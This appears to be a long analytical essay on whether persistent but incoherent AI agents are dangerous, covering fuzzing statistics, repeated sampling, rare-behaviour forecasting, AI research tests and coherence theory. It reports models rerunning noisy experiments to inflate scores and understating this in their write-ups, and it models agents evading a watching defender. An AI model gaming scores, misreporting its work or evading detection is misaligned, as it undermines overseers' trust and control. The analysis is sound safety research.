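The estimate also applies only to the fuzzer that produced the data. A different fuzzer generates different inputs, which can expose different failures. In Miller's 2020 study, some of the Linux failures appeared only with much longer inputs than earlier studies had used. The estimate is also limited to flaws that the checker can recognise. In Böhme's example, a fuzzer might generate an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers, but the flaw would go undetected because nothing crashed.

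Two later studies found that the estimates can be too low or too high. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the standard methods substantially understate the risk for coverage-guided fuzzers. The formula assumes fixed odds, but a fuzzer that saves useful inputs can improve its odds as it runs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found that the formula can overstate the risk when pieces of code always run together. In the paper's example, the hundredth input is the first to go down a long branch, and the number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives 1,021/100, or about 10, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached something no other input reached. Only 3 of the 100 did, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs,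 their typical error was a fifth of the old formula's.

Organisations have relied on fuzzing without any such estimate. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer could be used to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company told him that the researcher in charge decided mostly from experience. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes an audit of popular open-source projects and warns that serious vulnerabilities can survive years of testing by OSS-Fuzz, even in mature projects.

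### How far to trust the experiments

Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found problems with the experiments in every one. They then used over 50,000 hours of processor time to check whether the problems mattered, mainly by comparing the fuzzer AFL with AFLFast, a modified version meant to be better.

Luck had a large effect. On one program, a run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs while a run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast, so anyone who compared only those two runs would have wrongly concluded that AFL was better. Nearly three-fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs. The starting input mattered just as much. On the same program, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs starting from an empty file but only 24 starting from a small valid one,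 about the same as AFL.

The worst problem was counting bugs, because many inputs can trigger the same one. Researchers use automatic rules to discard the duplicates. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs that one common rule had classed as unique, tested them against the developers' later repairs, and found that just nine repairs together stopped all the crashes.

These results cast much more doubt on the claim that one search method beats another than on the claim that random search finds real faults. An input that crashes a program proves there is a fault, even if the experimenter counted faults badly. Miller's teams also avoided this kind of duplication by counting programs that failed rather than crashing inputs. The 68-to-16 comparison between AFL and angr is only suggestive, since it used one set of programs for one day.

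Böhme and Falk's results are more reliable because they compare each fuzzer with itself and repeated their runs. But most of the runs lasted six hours, while Klees and colleagues recommend at least 24, and the largest set had only four repetitions. Their law is therefore a good guide to how the computing power needed grows, but not to exactly what thousands of times more of it would find. Böhme and Falk also suggest comparing fuzzers by the time each takes to find the same bugs. This is a better measure because a small difference in coverage after equal time can hide an enormous difference in efficiency.

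### The old flaws that Claude Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The model found flaws that decades of testing had missed, which is the best evidence that random search cannot replace understanding.

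Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, it found several vulnerabilities and combined them. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering.

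The FFmpeg case shows a limit of coverage feedback, which gives a fuzzer little help once it has reached a line of code. If the line fails only when certain rare values occur together, the fuzzer has to find them by chance. If those five million runs had been independent attempts, they would imply that each had less than about a one in 1.7 million chance of triggering the flaw. A model that reads the code can work backwards from the failure to the values that would cause it.

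Comprehension alone does not seem to explain the finds, though. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, both fuzzers and human reviewers, who presumably understood the code, had missed the FFmpeg flaw. The same article reports that Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw over roughly 1,000 runs, for under $20,000 in total. If only one of those runs succeeded, each run had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and somebody who had tried the model once or twice would almost certainly have concluded that it could not find the flaw.

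Comprehension and repetition probably both made the difference, with comprehension making the repetition affordable. A thousand runs for $20,000 is $20 a run. If a processor core costs five cents an hour and tests 1,000 inputs a second, the same $20 would buy about 1.4 billion random inputs. In Böhme and Paul's terms, c is then around a billion, far above any limit they calculated. The model would still be the better buy if random inputs triggered the flaw less than about once in 1.4 trillion attempts, which is believable for a flaw that survived 27 years. This is not a controlled comparison, because the prices are illustrative and the five million runs and the thousand runs concern different flaws. A proper test would give a weaker model the same number of runs and compare both models' results from a single run with their results from a thousand.

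Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting Mythos Preview as powerful, but outsiders have examined some of the claims. Help Net Security reports that professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Epoch AI, a research group, collected results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in building attacks on known weaknesses.

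The Mythos finds are strong evidence against the idea that blind persistence will eventually find everything, though they are much weaker evidence against the threat model of an incoherent but tenacious agent. An agent can understand a piece of code during one run without keeping the same goal across a thousand runs, since a simple loop can keep starting new ones.

### When cheap search works

Fuzzing works as well as it does because each trial takes little time and computing power, a checker detects success automatically, the tester can restart cleanly after every failure, and the program does not adapt to being tested. Few situations outside software testing meet all four conditions.

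Random search's advantage depends on everything each attempt requires, including any delay before the next one. If a random input takes 10 milliseconds and a carefully chosen one takes 100, the careful method takes ten times as long, well past the limit of 4.1 for 90% confidence. But if the program runs on a distant server that adds one second to every attempt, the two methods take 1.01 and 1.10 seconds. The careful method then takes only 9% longer, and random search loses the speed advantage that made up for its wasted attempts. A fee, a limit on login attempts or a wait for human approval has the same effect.

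The rarer success is, the more accurate the checker also has to be. If one attempt in a million succeeds and the checker wrongly reports success in 1% of the failures, the searcher gets about 10,000 false alarms for each real success. Crash detectors rarely have this problem, but it could be severe for an agent that judges its own success, and such an agent may well stop at the first false alarm.

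Without a clean restart, each attempt begins in whatever state the last one left. In Böhme's example, entering "1+1" into a calculator program once gives the expected sum, but entering it again without clearing the display produces "1+11+1". He suggests running every test from an identical saved copy of the whole machine, which testers can do easily with virtual machines. An intruder cannot do this with someone else's network, but an agent can practise indefinitely on its own copy of the same software.

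Changes in the target can help or hinder a searcher. Shirai and colleagues linked many OSS-Fuzz finds to new code, which helps the fuzzer but isn't added in response to its failures. A defender who studies failed attempts and closes off whatever they were probing makes each later attempt less likely to succeed. If a searcher starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt, and every failure lets the defender reduce that chance by 1%, the searcher has less than a 10% chance of ever succeeding.

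## What repeated attempts by language models achieve

Most of a language model's failed attempts resemble a solution, whereas nearly all of a fuzzer's inputs are rubbish. The attempts also vary, because the model picks each word, or piece of a word, partly at random from the likely continuations. Anyone can therefore give the same model the same task a thousand times and test every answer, as a fuzzer tests inputs. Because the model's attempts reflect some knowledge of the task, each should be much more likely to succeed than a fuzzer's input, and repetition might matter less.

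### Pass@k

Researchers usually measure the effect of repetition with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. For independent attempts, this is the searcher's formula again, with k in place of n:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in a hundred.

In practice nobody knows p. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, part of a course on training language models, warns that putting a success rate from a few samples into the formula gives a biased answer. Suppose p is 10% and a tester makes a single attempt. The measured rate is then either 0 or 100%, and so is the estimate of pass@10. The estimates average 10%, although the true value is 65%. Researchers avoid this by making N attempts, with N larger than k, and counting the c that succeed. They then calculate how often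 k attempts drawn at random from the N would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 45%.

### Ten thousand tries at the same problem

In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), language models made up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because no attempt could draw on an earlier one, so it measured the effect of repetition alone.

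In a test on real problems reported in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Repeated attempts by a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt by a stronger one. Five attempts per problem by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem by GPT-4o, a stronger model, solved 24% for $39.

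The Pythia models solved none of the contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

The model's rare successes usually came from correct reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and judged more than 90% of it sound, even for problems that the model seldom got right. This weakens the comparison with fuzzing somewhat, because a fuzzer's one good input in a million involves no more understanding than the others.

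Someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct answers without an answer key, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model score them all. Over the same range of attempts, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer can't work when only one in a thousand is right, and the scoring model was not good enough to find that one.

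Even the automatic checkers had faults. For 11.3% of the software problems, the tests could pass a piece of code on one run and fail it on the next. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the checkers rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

### Why the average improves so slowly

On a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over many tasks, the failure rate often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law:

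average failure rate ≈ a·k⁻ᵇ

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. (They state the law for the negative logarithm of the average pass@k, which is nearly equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

The proposed explanation for the slow fall in the average failure rate is that a few tasks are extremely hard. Suppose the tasks' single-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% of tasks unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. A task with a 50% success rate, the average for this set, would have only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. Easy tasks are usually solved in the first few attempts, so later failures come mostly from the hard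 ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b, if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero and, under mild assumptions, only if it is. A smaller b means more very hard tasks. If b is 0.3, halving the average failure rate takes about ten times as many attempts. They checked this against Brown and colleagues' data for 128 mathematics problems and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law on average.

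Böhme and Falk found much the same pattern for fuzzers, where each further bug took a multiple of the effort of the last. A tenacious agent's average success rate over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to its chances on any particular one. A hundred attempts may be far more than one target needs and far too few for another, and a hundred failures aren't enough to tell whether the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a task on each attempt or will never solve it.

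### Rare behaviour in wide use

Before releasing a model, an AI company can test perhaps a few thousand prompts, but users may send billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million responses would probably never appear in the tests. Among a billion responses a day, it would occur about 100 times, even if no single copy of the model persisted.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare behaviour from small tests. For each prompt, they measured the probability, however small, that the model's response would show the behaviour. They then extrapolated from only the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.

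The extrapolation relies on the fact that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in a million responses (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it once in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about once in 460 responses, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

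Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts requesting dangerous information to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also gave a model many different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions that included an answer such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

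These are good results for a small test, but the forecasts went no further than 1,000 times its size, and real use can be a million times larger. The method also assumes that test prompts resemble those in real use. Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. An agent that changes its approach after each failure would also break this assumption.

### Six hundred and fifty failed ideas

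In August 2026, Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Scientific American explained that even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a vanishingly small share of the zeros could still lie elsewhere.

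The 650 failed ideas all came from Claude's first response to the request. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, then told it to try again. This time Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are other instances of the model, each with its own assignment. Two developed the key ideas and 13 contributed to them. Another 30 tried and failed to develop new ideas, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

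The checking was unusually strict. The subagents ran thousands of numerical tests against zeros with known positions, which could quickly expose wrong ideas. They reviewed one another's proofs, searched for counterexamples and re-proved the result from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, and Claude helped translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

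These results don't show that each idea had about a 1 in 650 chance of working, because the second session used a different method and went much deeper. Anthropic does not say how much that session owed to the earlier failures. The successful idea also combined a recent series of papers with one from 2000, which is far from blind search. Claude's persistence came partly from Sumner, whose encouragement Anthropic thinks helped it get past its initial doubts that it could make progress. Without a person who kept asking, the search might have ended after the first session.

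Three months later, Levent Alpöge, one of those Anthropic mathematicians, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. A checker this good lets people trust a result that is far too long for anyone to read.

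Stories like these leave out the searches that failed. OpenAI said that its published solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems cost under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate the success rate.

### Searches with weaker checkers

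Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did much worse when they had to invent a new way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Their goal was to match a recent method, invented by human researchers, that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its own method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

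Both models worked with a noisy score, because two nearly identical training runs can score differently by chance. When progress stalled, both models repeated such runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its repeats in its own.

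When a checker is noisy, repeated attempts raise the best score without improving the method. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will be about 1.9 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. In any of these cases, a human has to check all of the work.

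Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a task with no numerical score to improve. They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 one research question each, taken from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent's paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

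The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. But they weren't very tenacious in their search for an answer. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether those ideas worked. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

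The agents also used feedback badly. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues provided never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. However, the reviewer may not have been a reliable judge. Both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether it recognised quality or simply rejected everything.

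Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. If anything, the agents quickly dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. This makes it seem less likely that such agents habitually overstate their results, as happened in Epoch AI's test, though two papers and a handful of runs are too few to be sure. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the same failures.

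The contrast with the mathematics suggests that the checker matters, but the searches used different models and budgets, and inventing a training method may simply be harder. A case from AI engineering also supports this view. The LessWrong post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a method that continues to train a model while it works on a problem. It produced code for a common calculation that ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Speed is easy to measure, and the experts who had set the task called the result "legit". They judged that it used a similar strategy to the best humans but executed it better.

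### A task with ten steps

In all these tasks, a failed attempt wasted little more than time and money. An agent acting in the world often has to complete a chain of steps. Its chance of success then depends heavily on whether it keeps its progress after a failure and whether a failure can prevent further attempts.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent succeeds at each with probability 50% per try. If it can retry each step until it works, it needs two tries per step on average, or 20 in all. If any failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs on average. Most of those runs end within a step or two, so the average total is 2,046 tries, about a hundred times as many as when it can retry each step.

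Now let each failed try carry a 1% chance that someone notices and stops the agent for good. If the agent keeps its progress, its chance of completing a step with success rate p is

p / (p + 0.01·(1 − p))

and its chance of completing the task is that number to the tenth power.

| Success rate per step | Average tries, progress kept | Average runs, restart after any failure | Chance of finishing, progress kept | Chance of finishing, restart after any failure |
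|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 3 | 99% | 98% |
| 50% | 20 | 1,024 | about 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 billion | 42% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10²⁰ | 0.1% | practically zero |

The averages in the second and third columns assume that nobody stops the agent. The last two columns include the 1% risk.

An agent that succeeds half the time at each step finishes the task about 90% of the time if it can keep its progress. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time at each step would have to fail about 990 times to finish, and each failure risks discovery, so it finishes only about 0.1% of the time. This makes it nearly 900 times less likely to finish than the first agent, whereas without the risk of discovery it would just take 50 times as long. Persistence therefore makes up well for moderate incompetence but very badly for severe incompetence, at least when someone is watching. A defender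 who can undo the early steps moves the agent from the fourth column of the table to the fifth, which at 50% per step cuts its chance of finishing to a tenth of what it was.

The success rates are invented and, unlike those of a real agent, never change. An agent might get better at a step after failing it, or it might repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

### When the searcher learns

Until recently, there was little sign that models improved through repeated failures. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), three leading models played an obscure card-based game up to 30 times. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat. The choice of starting cards can double the highest achievable score, but the models tried few different sets.

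That has begun to change. Epoch AI's current page for the same test, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving 5 more of the game's 21 objectives when it had ten games to learn from instead of two. Other leading models gained 2 to 3. The gains seem to have limits, since Epoch AI stopped running 18-game trials after finding that the extra games made little difference.

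Some of the earlier failure to learn may have come from the surrounding software. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of puzzle games under the official setup, and 38.3% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when space ran short. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but the explanation makes sense, because a model that cannot remember its reasoning has to work out the same things repeatedly.

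Models therefore depend less on two of the four conditions that make fuzzing work. Each trial can take more time and computing power, because models need fewer trials when they understand the task and learn from failures. They also have less need for a ready-made checker during an attempt, because they can often judge whether unfinished work is making progress. AFL could build a JPEG only because the decoder's code revealed each small advance, while Claude could tell from a page of algebra that an idea was worth pursuing. But judging final success is still a problem, as the inflated training results show.

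A cleverer searcher can succeed with fewer failures, but it still needs the other two conditions, a clean restart and a target that doesn't respond to failed attempts. The environment determines whether these conditions hold. The mathematics, programming and board-game tests all provided both, so their results are weak evidence about how agents would fare against a defender.

A model that learns from its failures is also no longer searching at random. Brown and colleagues' isolated attempts are the closest to fuzzing, and they show that repetition without memory can multiply a weak model's success rate. In the later cases, the agent has to carry over a lesson from the last failure and some idea of what would count as progress. It can keep both in a file of notes while making plenty of errors, and neither requires one stable set of goals across everything it does. But unlike a fuzzer, it has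 to keep working towards the same result within the task.

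## Whether more capable models become more coherent

If models become more coherent as they become more capable, the coherent planners of the standard threat model will eventually replace incoherent agents. There is an old theoretical argument for expecting this, but more recent measurements of actual models have given mixed results.

### Why inconsistent preferences cost something

Suppose a customer prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. She is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers her a free swap to onion, and another back to mushroom, and she accepts both. She ends up with the mushroom slice and one penny less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, because the seller can repeat it until the customer runs out of pennies. The example is from Yudkowsky's *Coherent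 decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

The best-known theorem about consistent preferences is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. It concerns lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out its four assumptions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
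- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y in the agent's view, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y, if it gets the same lottery Z the other 70% of the time. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

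Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. That means there is a way of assigning a number u to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where each p is the probability of the outcome x beside it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an apple is worth 1 to the agent, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. A coin flip that pays an orange or three plums has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so the agent should give up an apple for it. No such numbers fit the pizza customer's preferences, which break transitivity.

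Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that people couldn't see the mistakes that a powerful enough machine still made, so it would look coherent to them. His argument is about agents much more capable than their observers. It doesn't yet apply to AI agents that repeat themselves or report work they haven't done, because people can see those mistakes.

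### What the theorem leaves open

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. The pizza customer might also enjoy swapping slices. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares such cases to paying an airline to fly somewhere and then come home. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

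It follows that an agent can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between maximising utility and pursuing goals. Training may provide that connection. Developers now reward models for outcomes such as a passed test, and a model that repeats itself without making progress achieves fewer of them. This gives the model some reason to prioritise outcomes, which the theorem doesn't. The strength of this effect depends on the training, so it has to be measured.

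Thornley objects that exploitation appears nowhere in the theorem. Showing that an agent will satisfy the axioms requires a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, and those arguments depend on assumptions about how the agent trades.

The argument for completeness is the most vulnerable. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. It might then swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing.

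But it can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If it has given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can work backwards from them. An agent can therefore avoid these money pumps without maximising expected utility.

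The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which an agent that starts every run afresh can't do. Such an agent could be exploited and still do harm. The pizza customer loses only a penny per circuit, and a searcher that already wastes 999 attempts in 1,000 can probably tolerate some further waste. The theory gives a reason to expect pressure towards coherence where incoherence causes large losses, but it doesn't show that training will produce a coherent agent or that an agent must be coherent to do damage.

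### Asking people

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein tested the opposite hypothesis, that more intelligent entities are less coherent. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had, or were working towards, a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five participants ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence.

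Sohl-Dickstein asked the participants who ranked entities by coherence to consider how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising "a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess". He did not tell participants his hypothesis, gave each of them the entities in a random order, and asked nobody to rank both qualities.

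Within each of the three categories (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), participants ranked the more intelligent entities as less coherent. They also ranked the models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The wording may be partly responsible, since a large company can have many goals, and so fit no simple utility function, without undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein, who calls the study a pilot, also notes that people may rank a crow as less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's actions. An agent's apparent coherence is therefore poor evidence of its actual coherence. Yudkowsky expects observers to miss a superior agent's mistakes and judge it coherent, whereas the participants may have missed agents' plans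 and judged them incoherent.

Even an accurate ranking would be little help in judging danger. A comment on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the forum version of the essay, points out that the reassuring conclusion also assumes that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is more coherent. People's treatment of other animals makes that hard to believe. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking instead how much influence a system has on its environment.

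### How a model's errors divide

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements of error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The measure is easiest to follow in their programming experiments, where a model attempts the same task many times and automated tests check each attempt. If the model passes a particular test with probability p, then

error = 1 − p

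bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that improves from 20% to 90% makes an eighth as many errors and its variance falls, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9. With several tests, error-incoherence can differ from the pass rate. A model that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth also has a total error of 0.10, but its error-incoherence is zero because it fails in the same way every time. Rising error-incoherence therefore means that the errors a model still makes are less consistent, not that the model is becoming more erratic overall.

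In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Newer models have long since overtaken all of these. They took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and 500 real software problems from SWE-bench. The tasks also included questions about topics such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

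For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a cross-entropy version of the split, which penalises confident mistakes especially heavily. They asked the frontier models for a probability for each option, so a model could express doubt instead of picking an answer at random. The squared-error version gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning

In every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. For example, when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues picked this question because it was one of the most variable in the set.

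Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty rather than length might explain the higher error-incoherence of longer attempts. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at that question's median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence. The same was true of software problems when they split the attempts by number of actions.

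Giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. When a model reasons for unusually long on a question, it may have got lost, whereas a larger budget may give it more chances to notice and correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues favour this explanation for the effect of larger budgets, but they had no access to how the companies implement them.

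They also averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as statistical theory predicts, and bias stayed the same.

### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions but level or higher on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

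The clearest rise in incoherence came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. Each model then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. As the models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. With scale, the models learned where the lowest point was faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

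This experiment is the closest to the theoretical dispute, since it trains a model to pursue one goal and then measures which part of the pursuit fails. But the models are tiny, and they were given their goal and shown every step. The result is some evidence that learning a goal is easier than pursuing it reliably over many steps, but very little evidence about which goals large models acquire on their own.

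Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail on complex tasks mostly in inconsistent ways, except when the training objective is badly chosen. Part of a model's bias is the gap between its behaviour and the training objective, and the rest is the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Greater capability should reduce the first part, along with the variance, but it can't reduce the second. If a checker rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will do the wrong thing more dependably. The researchers believe their tasks had no serious fault of this kind, so their results don't show how often such faults occur.

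### What the critics dispute

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. If a model's variance is one in a thousand and its bias term is one in a million, its error-incoherence is about 0.999, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. The critique also says the paper emphasizes its results selectively, since error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most comparisons. And it argues that the small models in the artificial task were biased because they lacked ability, not because they pursued the wrong goal.

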